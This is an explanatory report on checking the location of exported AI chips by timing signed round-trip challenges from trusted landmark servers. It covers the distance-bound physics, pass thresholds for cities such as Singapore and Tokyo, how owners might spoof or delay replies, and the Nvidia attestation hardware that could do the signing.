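# Verifying the location of AI chips by network round-trip time

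## What the method is and why it was proposed for AI chips

Round-trip location verification is a way to check where an AI chip is by timing how quickly it answers a message. Researchers and officials also call it delay-based or ping-based location verification. A "ping" is a very short message that one computer sends another only to time the reply. The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China and a number of other countries, and the main proposed use of the method is to find out whether a chip sold to a permitted country has since gone to a restricted one.

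A server can use the round-trip time of a message to work out the maximum distance to a chip, without anyone having to visit the data centre or take its owner's word. For example, a server in Singapore could check a chip that a data centre in Malaysia has bought. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other device holds and sends the result back, and the server stops the clock. If five milliseconds have passed, the chip can be at most 750 km away, because light travels about 1,500 km in that time and the message had to go out and come back. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes most of peninsular Malaysia and no part of China.

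If the response takes 60 milliseconds instead, the radius grows to 9,000 km, and the circle includes China and nearly all the rest of Asia. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Malaysia behind a slow or indirect connection, so a long response time rules out very little compared with a short one.

The server in Singapore is a *landmark*, a trusted server at a known location that sends timed messages to a chip. The *round-trip time* (RTT) is the time from sending a message to receiving the answer. The *distance bound* is the farthest the answering device can be from the landmark, given the RTT and an assumed signal speed. The secret key is the *device key*, which the manufacturer builds into the chip. An *attestation* is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and state to a remote party. Advanced AI chips can already produce attestations, so the method may need new software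 but no new hardware. Each chip sends and receives messages through its *host*, a server with an ordinary processor and network card. The chip's owner, who is the party under suspicion, normally controls the host.

### What sellers and officials cannot see

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

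The sales chain explains much of this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors, who usually sell to resellers. There are a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them. Sellers must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, but Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the law gives companies reason to do only the minimum of checking. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast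 Asia.

Grunewald told the news site Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country to import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears.

Inspections catch some of this, but smugglers have learned to deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives cited press reports that smugglers with notice of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines. In 2026, prosecutors made a similar allegation against three men affiliated with Super Micro. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the alleged scheme, inspectors saw non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels, and one defendant posed as an assistant from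 the facility's local law firm. One attraction of a check that relies on a chip's device key is that extracting the key should be far harder than printing a serial number.

### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing that "yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to the news report *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

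The most widely cited estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist at CNAS, who put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from press reports about sellers and the volumes those sellers handled, rather than counting individual cases.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate that covers the period up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2023, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median number of actual chips is about 466,000 over two years. Of these, 169,000 fall in 2024, which is not far from the CNAS figure.

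The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Epoch based part of its model on the CNAS one, which starts from the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles. The other part starts from diversions alleged in indictments and the press, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. This adjustment is very uncertain because Epoch allows that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion has been detected. Grunewald and Fist want location checks partly to get better data, since a check on each device would show which ones had gone missing and who had sold them.

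Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but a mismatch in customs data doesn't prove it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that advanced chips going to Malaysia or Singapore have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes both countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as high-diversion destinations. The licence requirement gives officials a say before a sale, but it doesn't show them where the chip is a year later.

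### Why not satellite positioning or an IP address

AI chips run in data centres, where walls, metal and radio interference block satellite positioning signals. In good conditions, GPS can place a receiver within about three metres, which is far more accurate than any timing over the internet.

The more serious problem is that GPS signals can be faked. Civilian signals aren't encrypted, so someone with a small transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024), the main source for the method, cites one demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) Some receivers can resist fake signals, but they typically need extra antennas or gyroscopes, and an AI chip has little room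 for them. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly reserved for military use.

An IP address, the number the internet uses to route traffic to a machine, is free to look up, and public records tie many addresses to places. But the owner of a smuggled chip can defeat the lookup by sending traffic through a proxy, an intermediary machine in a permitted country whose address appears in place of the real one. Methods that infer a position from nearby wifi networks or mobile masts have the same weakness. IAPS cites a proof of concept against this kind of check that cost its maker less than $120.

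In all these cases the owner can fake the evidence from his own premises. With timing, he can delay an answer as much as he likes, but he cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Delay only makes the chip look farther from the landmark, which raises suspicion. This holds as long as the chip itself answers, rather than a device closer to the landmark, and no one can send signals faster than the assumed speed. IAPS puts the method's precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique, which is too coarse to locate a building but often good enough to tell Malaysia from China.

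Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) came to a similar ranking, which one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based timing met all four criteria. GPS, video inspection, inspection by mail and inventory software all fell short on security, and some fell short on other criteria too.

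### Three questions that need different evidence

For export control, the question is usually whether the chip is outside restricted territory. In an *exclusion test*, the chip passes if the circle drawn around a landmark by the distance bound contains no restricted territory. One landmark can be enough, because the chip's exact position within the circle doesn't matter. An owner who delays the chip's response enlarges the circle, which makes the chip more likely to fail. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier "anti-smuggling" problem and describes a solution as "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible".

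To check whether a chip is where its owner says it is, the regulator also needs a register of every chip's declared location and landmarks near those locations, because the circle must be small to narrow down the chip's position much. Even with a very short RTT, the chip could be anywhere inside the circle. IAPS gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Gdańsk, Poland, but is actually in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. At the speed of light, that distance adds at most two thirds of a millisecond to the round trip.

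The hardest task is to locate a chip anywhere in the world with no prior claim to test. The regulator needs RTTs to several landmarks and a model of how long messages normally take to travel a given distance. These give a *position estimate*, a best guess that is weaker than a bound. It could help to trace stolen chips or detect a large undeclared cluster, although IAPS considers detecting clusters impractical once the resolution is coarser than several kilometres. An owner can also push the estimate towards a false location by delaying the answers to some landmarks and not others, whereas a bound stays true however much delay the owner adds.

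Any of these checks can produce a *false alarm*, when a chip in a permitted place fails, or a *missed diversion*, when a chip in a restricted place passes. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore gives little help between export and installation. During that period the regulator knows only that an expected reply has not arrived, which may mean theft, a late delivery or a server that nobody has switched on.

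### Who might try to cheat

How much security is enough depends on the opponent. IAPS uses three classes, which it takes from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers:

- *Minimally adversarial* owners spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. US technology companies are the example, and basic security will do. Even GPS might serve here, because the threat of punishment does most of the work.
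- *Covertly adversarial* owners will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. IAPS has in mind international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, and asks for exceptionally secure software or hardware.
- *Openly adversarial* owners, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. Against them IAPS wants provably secure technology.

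The shell company doesn't quite fit its class. A reseller who hopes to sell again next year has reason to fear exposure, but a company that disappears after one shipment has much less, provided the chips arrive before anyone checks. With such a company, it matters a lot how soon after delivery the first check happens and how quickly someone acts on it.

IAPS argues that an imperfect check is still useful because it deters cautious actors, raises the cost of evasion for others, and occasionally catches someone who makes a mistake. It does not claim that timing would stop a determined state.

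### Where the idea came from

The technique predates the export controls, and computer scientists were already working out how to locate machines on the internet in 2001. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) draws on that research for ways to turn past delay measurements into a likely position. In 2004 Gueye and colleagues published a method that first measures how long messages take to travel between landmarks, to establish how delay relates to distance on the real network. In the 2010s researchers applied the same tools to cloud storage. Gondree and Peterson, among others, proposed timing a provider's answers so that customers whose contracts keep data in one country could check that the provider had not moved it somewhere cheaper without telling them.

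Most of the delay-based schemes come from that setting and were designed against the same opponent, a provider trying to save money, which IAPS classes as minimally adversarial. Gondree and Peterson stated that their method assumed the sites were not connected by a private network much better than the public internet. A state-backed chip smuggler might well have such a network.

The method was first proposed for AI chips in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to two publications from that year, one by Aarne and colleagues and one by Brass and Aarne. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls Brass and Aarne's the most detailed analysis. Others have since built a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips, and members of Congress have introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI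 chips. Nvidia says it will require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

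## What a round-trip time proves about distance

The round-trip time that a landmark measures consists of the message's travel time to the chip, the time the chip takes to produce the answer, and the answer's travel time back.

### The distance bound

Let d be the distance from the landmark to the chip, v the highest speed at which a signal could travel, and p the time the chip spends preparing its answer. Each journey takes at least d/v, so

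RTT ≥ 2d/v + p

Solving for the distance gives the bound:

d ≤ v × (RTT − p) / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum, so two endpoints can be at most 150 km apart for each millisecond of RTT. In ordinary optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 100 km.

Half the round-trip time gives a valid limit on distance even if the two journeys take different times, as they often do on the internet because the answer may return by a different route. Suppose the message takes 2 ms to arrive and the answer takes 6 ms to come back. The chip is then no farther away than a signal can travel in 2 ms, so it is also within the distance a signal can travel in 4 ms, the average. Equal journey times matter only when estimating the chip's position. For that, IAPS treats half the RTT as the one-way delay in a later outline of how to build such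 a system. The distance limit also doesn't require a clock at the chip, since the landmark records both the start and the end.

The formula comes from *distance bounding*, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1994. According to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), it protects systems such as contactless payment cards and wireless car keys from thieves who relay the signal from a card or key that is somewhere else. The reader times the reply to check that the card is beside it. Besides the speed limit, the method assumes that the challenge is random, according to *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding among groups of devices. A device that could predict the challenge could answer before receiving it.

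*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the Brands–Chaum bound with the processing time p subtracted, and warns that an attacker can exploit this if the device normally needs a long time to compute its reply. The attacker can overclock the device (run it faster than its rated speed) and place it farther away than the bound allows. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) puts the extra distance at 15 cm for each nanosecond saved, which is equivalent to 150 km for each millisecond. An error of 15 cm matters for a car key but not for a regulator, whereas speeding up a signature that normally takes about a millisecond could cause an error large enough for a regulator to care about.

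In an exclusion test, it is safest to set p to zero and treat the whole RTT as travel time. The resulting circle is larger than necessary but still contains the chip. Proximity checks for cards and keys can instead allow time for processing. *Association-based Privacy Attacks* gives their pass threshold as the light travel time plus a processing allowance, so that genuine cards that compute slowly still pass. If a regulator allowed chips 2 ms for processing and an owner found a way to sign in 0.5 ms, the other 1.5 ms could be used for travel, and the chip could be 225 km farther away than the regulator believed.

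### How fast a signal can travel

The other choice is v. These are the main candidates:

| Medium | Speed (km per ms) | Greatest distance per ms of RTT |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 300 | 150 km |
| Microwave link through air | just under 300 | about 150 km |
| Hollow-core fibre | about 299 | about 149 km |
| Ordinary glass fibre | about 200 | about 100 km |

IAPS uses the speed of light in fibre for its main calculations, since fibre carries nearly all long-distance internet traffic. It offers the speed of light in a vacuum for the worst case, in which an owner has radio or satellite links. Only the vacuum speed gives a limit that is physically impossible to beat.

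Some links are faster than glass fibre. Financial traders built chains of microwave towers because fibre was too slow for them. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) reports one such connection with an RTT of 8.5 ms, 0.6 ms more than light would need, so its two ends are about 1,185 km apart. If we assumed fibre speed, we would calculate from the same RTT that they were at most 850 km apart. A circle of that radius around a landmark at one end would miss the other end by more than 300 km. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Abdu Jyothi and colleagues, 2018) describes a relay of about 20 links between Chicago and New Jersey that runs within 1% of the light-speed minimum.

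Microwave towers need a clear line of sight, and Bhattacherjee and colleagues put the longest practical hop at around 100 km, so a wide stretch of open sea is a serious obstacle. Hollow-core fibre needs no line of sight, and it guides light through an air-filled channel instead of solid glass. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) gives the fibre's group index as about 1.003, so a signal travels about 0.3% slower than in a vacuum, with 31% less delay than in ordinary fibre.

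In 2018, Bhattacherjee and colleagues treated this kind of fibre as a future possibility. Saber and Jiang report that by 2026 Microsoft was running live traffic over more than 1,200 km of it and planned 15,000 km, Amazon had disclosed a few installations, and the fibre maker YOFC and the operator China Mobile had deployed commercial links in China. Saber and Jiang work for Huawei's Canadian research centre and argue for wider use of the technology, but the deployments they list are enough to affect location checks. Fibre speed once looked close to a fact about networks, and now a verifier has to assume which kind of fibre the chip's owner has.

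The usual figure for ordinary fibre, 200 km per ms, is also slightly too low. If hollow-core fibre carries signals at 299 km per ms and cuts delay by 31%, then ordinary fibre carries them at about 206 km per ms. Rounding down to 200 is fine for a rough estimate, but when calculating a bound it makes the circle's radius 3% too small, or about 30 km on a radius of 1,000 km.

Using the speed of light in fibre to convert round-trip time (RTT) to distance is cautious only for ordinary connections, which are much slower than a straight fibre because cables wander and equipment adds delay. Researchers often call this speed cautious, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) do in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* when checking where rented AI chips are. In one of their tests, the nearest reference point measured an RTT of 0.79 ms, which they convert to 79 km. At the speed of light in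 a vacuum, the same RTT converts to about 118 km.

The light-speed bound can also cause false alarms about honest owners. Bhattacherjee and colleagues calculated that even the shortest routes through all the known fibre conduits in their American data would take 1.93 times as long as light on a direct path. The slower speed of light in glass accounts for a factor of 1.5, and detours account for the rest. Actual internet round trips take three to four times as long as light would on a direct path, so a light-speed calculation makes an ordinary chip look three to four times as far away as it is. IAPS applied the vacuum speed of light to real ping times and thought that false alarms might occur in more than half of cases. It gives no breakdown by place, and the rate must depend heavily on how close the landmarks are to the chips and to the border.

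### Why a long time proves nothing

Distance sets a minimum for the RTT and nothing sets a maximum, so a long RTT is consistent with any distance down to zero.

Ordinary internet routing can make RTT a poor guide to distance even when nobody is cheating. IAPS found an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times as far from Seoul. In another IAPS example, the one-way time from Osaka to Shanghai was 24.24 ms. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 4,848 km in that time, more than three times the true distance. IAPS concludes only that China "cannot be ruled out". A chip in Osaka with a bad enough connection would produce the same time.

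Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" and describe the result of a successful check as an alibi. A check that places a chip in Singapore shows that it isn't in Shenzhen at that time, but a chip that fails the check could be in either place.

Timing can't prove that a chip is in China if its owner doesn't want it proved. A landmark in Shenzhen would measure a very short RTT to a chip across the street, which would prove the chip was in the area, but the owner can prevent this by delaying each answer by 50 ms. The method therefore works best when the owner of a legitimate chip wants to pass and the rules put the burden of passing on the owner.

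Avellar and Grunewald list artificial delay among the ways to evade location verification, since it can obscure where a chip is. Delay can undermine a position estimate, but in an exclusion test, which only tries to rule a location out, it helps the owner only if failing the test has no consequences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators treat a chip as being in a restricted location if they can't rule that location out. IAPS similarly recommends a hard time limit for answers. Making answers faster is the more serious attack. An owner might try this with fast private links, but no link can defeat a bound that already assumes signals travel at light speed.

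### Why the shortest of many measurements counts

Network delay varies with other traffic, so a landmark that sends 20 messages can get 20 different round-trip times. Each time gives a true upper limit on the chip's distance, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit. If the times range from 6 ms to 15 ms, the chip is at most 900 km away, based on the speed of light.

IAPS's implementation outline recommends using the minimum of a series of round-trip times, typically 20 measurements. Averaging is the usual way to handle noisy measurements when errors can go in either direction, but network delays only lengthen the measured time. *Association-based Privacy Attacks* compares the average response time with a threshold in its card and key checks, but over long internet routes the average would include congestion delays unrelated to distance.

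When the threshold is based on the speed of light, repeating the test reduces false alarms without adding missed diversions. An honest chip that fails because the network is busy can try again and may eventually pass when traffic is lighter, while a chip that is too far away will fail every time. In most other tests, extra attempts also give a cheat more chances to pass by luck.

The measurements must come from a period too short for anyone to have moved the chip, since a test passed in January doesn't show where the chip is in March. The timing equipment must also be reliable, because a single falsely low reading would override all the correct ones.

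### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's RTT to the chip defines a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. Suppose two landmarks 1,000 km apart each measure an RTT of 6 ms. At light speed, both circles have a radius of 900 km. They overlap in a lens about 800 km wide and 1,500 km long, with a third of the area of either circle. If each circle contains restricted territory but the lens contains none, the two measurements together can show that the chip is outside restricted territory, which neither could show alone.

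Extra delay can never shrink the overlap, so if two circles don't overlap, there is a mistake somewhere. Perhaps a landmark isn't where its operator says, a clock is wrong, a signal travelled faster than the assumed speed, or two different devices answered.

The tests by Alpay and Alpay show how much the precision of a location estimate depends on having one landmark nearby. In the first, they measured round-trip times between 30 landmarks around the world and a rented machine that its provider said was in Sofia. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap of the circles excluded nine distant cities, including Tokyo, Mumbai and New York, but still included Reykjavik.

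The researchers located another machine, with an Nvidia B200 chip, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers and organisations. Of the 169 devices that got an answer, the nearest produced the 79 km circle, and the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The improvement came mainly from having a device nearby. For a third machine, whose nearest usable device was farther away, the smallest circle was 298 km.

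One of the 169 devices reported an RTT of under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far from the machine for that to be physically possible. The registered location was almost certainly wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded the reading because it conflicted with all the others. A regulator that relied on one landmark would have had no other readings to compare it with, and an honest landmark with a wrong address can produce a false pass as easily as a dishonest one.

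### The pass threshold

For an exclusion test nobody needs to draw a circle each time. Let d now stand for the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. The chip passes if its distance bound is smaller than d, which means

RTT < 2d/v

A regulator can calculate this number once for each landmark. The table gives it for four cities, assuming China is the only restricted country. The distances and thresholds are this report's own great-circle calculations from map coordinates. They are accurate to about 10 km and assume the chip takes no time to sign.

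| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Distance | Threshold at light speed | Threshold at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,975 km | 13.2 ms | 19.8 ms |
| Tokyo | Eastern tip of Jilin | 1,080 km | 7.2 ms | 10.8 ms |
| Osaka | Eastern tip of Jilin | 957 km | 6.4 ms | 9.6 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian coast | 180 km | 1.2 ms | 1.8 ms |

Singapore is a favourable place to measure from because it is far from Hainan, China's southern island province. A chip that answers within about 13 ms must be closer than Hainan, since no signal travels faster than light. Many ordinary connections in Malaysia are fast enough to meet this limit. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 310 km from Singapore, so light would need about 2 ms for the round trip, and a connection three to four times slower would need 6 to 8 ms. Penang, at about 600 km, is marginal because the same multiples give 12 to 16 ms.

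China also holds reefs in the South China Sea, the nearest of them about 1,300 km from Singapore. If a regulator counted them, the threshold would fall to just under 9 ms. Kuala Lumpur would usually still pass, but Penang would not. Smugglers are unlikely to run a large data centre on a reef, but someone has to decide which territory counts as restricted before anyone can calculate d. Adding other countries to the list can also shorten d.

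In Taipei the whole exchange must fit into 1.2 ms. A chip in the same city can manage this if its connection is direct and it signs quickly, since 20 km of fibre takes 0.2 ms there and back. A chip in Taichung, about 130 km away, cannot, because even a perfectly straight fibre would take 1.3 ms. The fibre-speed threshold of 1.8 ms would let a chip in Taichung pass on a good line, but using it means trusting that nobody in Fujian has a link faster than fibre.

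These examples suggest that if ordinary connections take s times as long as light, a landmark can clear honest chips up to about d/s away, where d is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted place. With s between three and four, that range is roughly 490 to 660 km around Singapore and 45 to 60 km around Taipei, before allowing for signing time. IAPS finds a similar pattern using its own coverage rule, which requires the nearest restricted place to lie beyond the distance bound. It expects a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, one landmark may cover only a single metropolitan area.

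### Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the method with a chip that a Japanese company installs in central Tokyo. It assumes the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 km away, and uses published ping times between data centres in the two cities. The average one-way time is 4.665 ms, an RTT of 9.33 ms. At 200 km per ms, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, so IAPS concludes that it is "implausible" that the chip is in China.

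At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius is about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so it falls just inside. The measurement rules out Shanghai only on the assumption that the signal went through ordinary fibre.

That assumption is quite strong for Shanghai. To answer in time from there, an owner would need a chip that signed instantly and signals that averaged about 292 km per ms along the straight line between the cities. Ordinary fibre is far too slow. Hollow-core fibre would be fast enough if its route were at most about 2.5% longer than the straight line, which would be remarkable for a cable across the East China Sea. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about cables as well as on physics.

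The part of China nearest to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, not Shanghai. The tip is near where China, Russia and North Korea meet, only about 957 km from Osaka, and the 933 km circle misses it by some 25 km. Using 206 km per ms for ordinary fibre instead of the rounded 200 increases the radius to about 960 km, enough to reach the tip. The practical risk is tiny, because a chip there would still need a perfectly straight cable under the Sea of Japan and across a strip of Russian or North Korean land to reply in time. But when the circle ends close to a border, rounding the speed can change the result.

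North Korea is well inside the circle, with its nearest coast roughly 770 km from Osaka. IAPS acknowledges this problem in a note, but considers the country too poorly connected to the internet for a chip there to reach Osaka in under 5 ms. It adds that such traffic would look odd in other ways.

A landmark in Tokyo makes all these judgements about China unnecessary. The threshold there is about 7.2 ms at light speed. A chip in the same city might be connected by 50 km of cable, which adds half a millisecond to the round trip and leaves more than 6 ms for network equipment and signing. If North Korea and the Russian-held islands off Hokkaido were also on the list, the threshold would be slightly under 7 ms, which is still generous for a connection within one city. A chip in Shanghai, about 1,760 km from Tokyo, would need at least 11.7 ms even if its signals travelled in a straight line at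 light speed.

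## How a timed reply is tied to a particular chip

A distance bound applies to whatever device sent the reply. An ordinary ping doesn't identify that device, because any machine at the right internet address can reply. The owner of a smuggled chip could leave a cheap server in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place. Location checks therefore replace the ping with a challenge that only one chip can answer.

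### The exchange, step by step

1. The landmark generates a new random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip's host.
2. The host passes the number to the chip.
3. The chip signs the number with its device key.
4. The host sends the signature back to the landmark.
5. The landmark notes the time of arrival, which gives the RTT.
6. The landmark checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, which states that this key belongs to this chip.

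The check happens after timing ends, so its duration doesn't affect the measurement. The landmark can also collect the certificate beforehand. Computer components often prove their identity through a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), and *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) divides its authentication stage into digest, certificate and challenge messages. The landmark needs to time only the challenge, because the other messages don't need a new answer every time.

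The number must be new each time. If a landmark in Singapore sent the same number twice, the owner could save the first signature on a server near the landmark and replay it within a fraction of a millisecond, wherever the chip was. A predictable number would allow the same attack, because the chip could sign it in advance. The number must also be long. A 20-bit number has about a million possible values, and a chip that signed one per second would sign them all in 12 days. With 256 bits, nobody could store more than a negligible share of the signatures.

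The landmark should keep the time. In the simplest version that IAPS describes, the chip sends a message stamped with the current time, and the travel time is the arrival time on the landmark's clock minus that timestamp. If the chip's clock is 5 ms fast, the one-way journey appears 5 ms shorter and the chip appears up to 1,500 km closer. A chip that sets its clock over the network also depends on messages that pass through the owner's equipment, and IAPS notes that precise timekeeping on the chip has security problems too. When the landmark keeps the time, the chip needs a clock only if it is designed to shut down after too long without a successful check.

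In some designs, the chip does the timing instead of the landmark. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a chip that measures its distance from known servers as it starts up. A private data centre could impersonate those servers and make the chip wrongly place itself 5 ms from a Google server, so Best would make the servers prove their identity too. An impostor gains much less when the landmark does the timing. It could get the chip to sign numbers it chose, but none of them would match the next number from the real landmark.

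### What the host does

Most AI chips cannot run this exchange over the internet by themselves, because they are built for calculation and rely on the host server's processor for almost everything else. In IAPS's implementation outline, that processor handles the connection, passes the challenge to the chip and returns the chip's signed response. Existing attestation services work in much the same way. For example, the client software for Intel's Trust Authority collects evidence from the Nvidia driver on the chip's server and sends it off for checking.

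The owner controls the host and can make it delay or drop answers, though neither helps him pass an exclusion test. He can also make it forward the challenge to a chip somewhere else, but the extra distance adds to the round-trip time the landmark measures.

The host must not be able to produce the signature itself. IAPS therefore wants the host to relay signed messages but not generate them, and wants safeguards against the host copying the chip's credentials or using them remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that an owner who could read the key could load it onto another chip elsewhere, and that chip would pass the test.

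The host also adds delay, because a challenge normally passes through a network card, an operating system and a driver before it reaches the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a shorter route, as part of a challenge system for monitoring how chips are used. The network card uses remote direct memory access to write challenges straight into the memory of the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip). This would save time, but the GPU's general computing cores compute the answers. Those cores normally run whatever program the owner loads, so they are a poor place for a device key.

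Another option is a security processor that can use the network directly, so that the host's processor would no longer have to handle the messages. Best says that Rambus's security processor runs a full networking stack, meaning all the software needed to communicate over the internet. The messages would still cross the owner's network. IAPS also sees an advantage in newer products that put the host's processor and the AI chip together, because the two cannot then be far apart.

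Data centre firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside, so IAPS expects owners to configure their networks to let the checks through. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists their participation as an open question.

### The hardware that could sign

Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, already sign the kind of message needed here. They do this for *confidential computing*, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The signed messages let the customer check, before sending any data, that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software built into the device.

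Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on an H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so they combined its patents and open driver code with their own experiments. They describe three small processors that handle security:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware that loads after it.
- The GPU System Processor manages the chip and agrees encryption keys with the driver on the host.
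- The Secure Processor, or SEC2, produces the signed attestation report.

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and only SEC2 can read it. The chip signs reports with a second key, the *attestation key*, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the identity key to certify the attestation key. A signature therefore depends on both the chip and the firmware it is running. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's own and checks with an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked.

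Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor handles attestation. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to an Nvidia talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Either would be adequate for a landmark, because the host controls neither processor.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange close to what a location check needs. A verifier sends a Hopper GPU a random number, and the GPU includes the number in its report and signs the report. The verifier in the paper is software on the same server, but the host could instead pass on a number from a landmark.

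The host can still interfere somewhat in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their control messages but leave much of the accompanying information readable and open to change. A hostile host might use this to repeat, reorder or omit messages. This is a weakness for confidential computing, but it matters less for verifying location, because none of these attacks produces a valid signature on a new number.

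A greater obstacle is that both papers describe attestation with confidential mode switched on, and that mode slows the chip. When Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on an H200, each token (a word or piece of a word) took 35% to 74% longer to generate in confidential mode, with less slowdown in larger batches. Few owners would accept this slowdown just to prove where a chip is. Nvidia would need to let the chip sign location challenges in its normal mode, or owners would have to switch modes for each check.

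Sources also disagree about whether confidential computing can cover several GPUs in a server at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that it didn't yet support work spread across multiple GPUs, and Gu and colleagues could use only one GPU at a time on their test machine. But NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* gives instructions for attesting all the H100s in a server together with the switches that connect them. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so a location check that worked on only one would be of little use.

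Less is public about Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Schambach and colleagues list Blackwell chips among those with confidential computing. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver code that SEC2 can also start the GPU System Processor on Blackwell, and they interpret this as Nvidia moving early security checks into SEC2. However, they ran their experiments only on the H100.

There is even less evidence for AMD's AI chips, which IAPS says "likely" include a security processor that could sign location challenges after a firmware update. Schambach and colleagues also name the IPU, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, as having a protected environment of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates software-based location checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It puts versions that strongly resist tampering in a later category.

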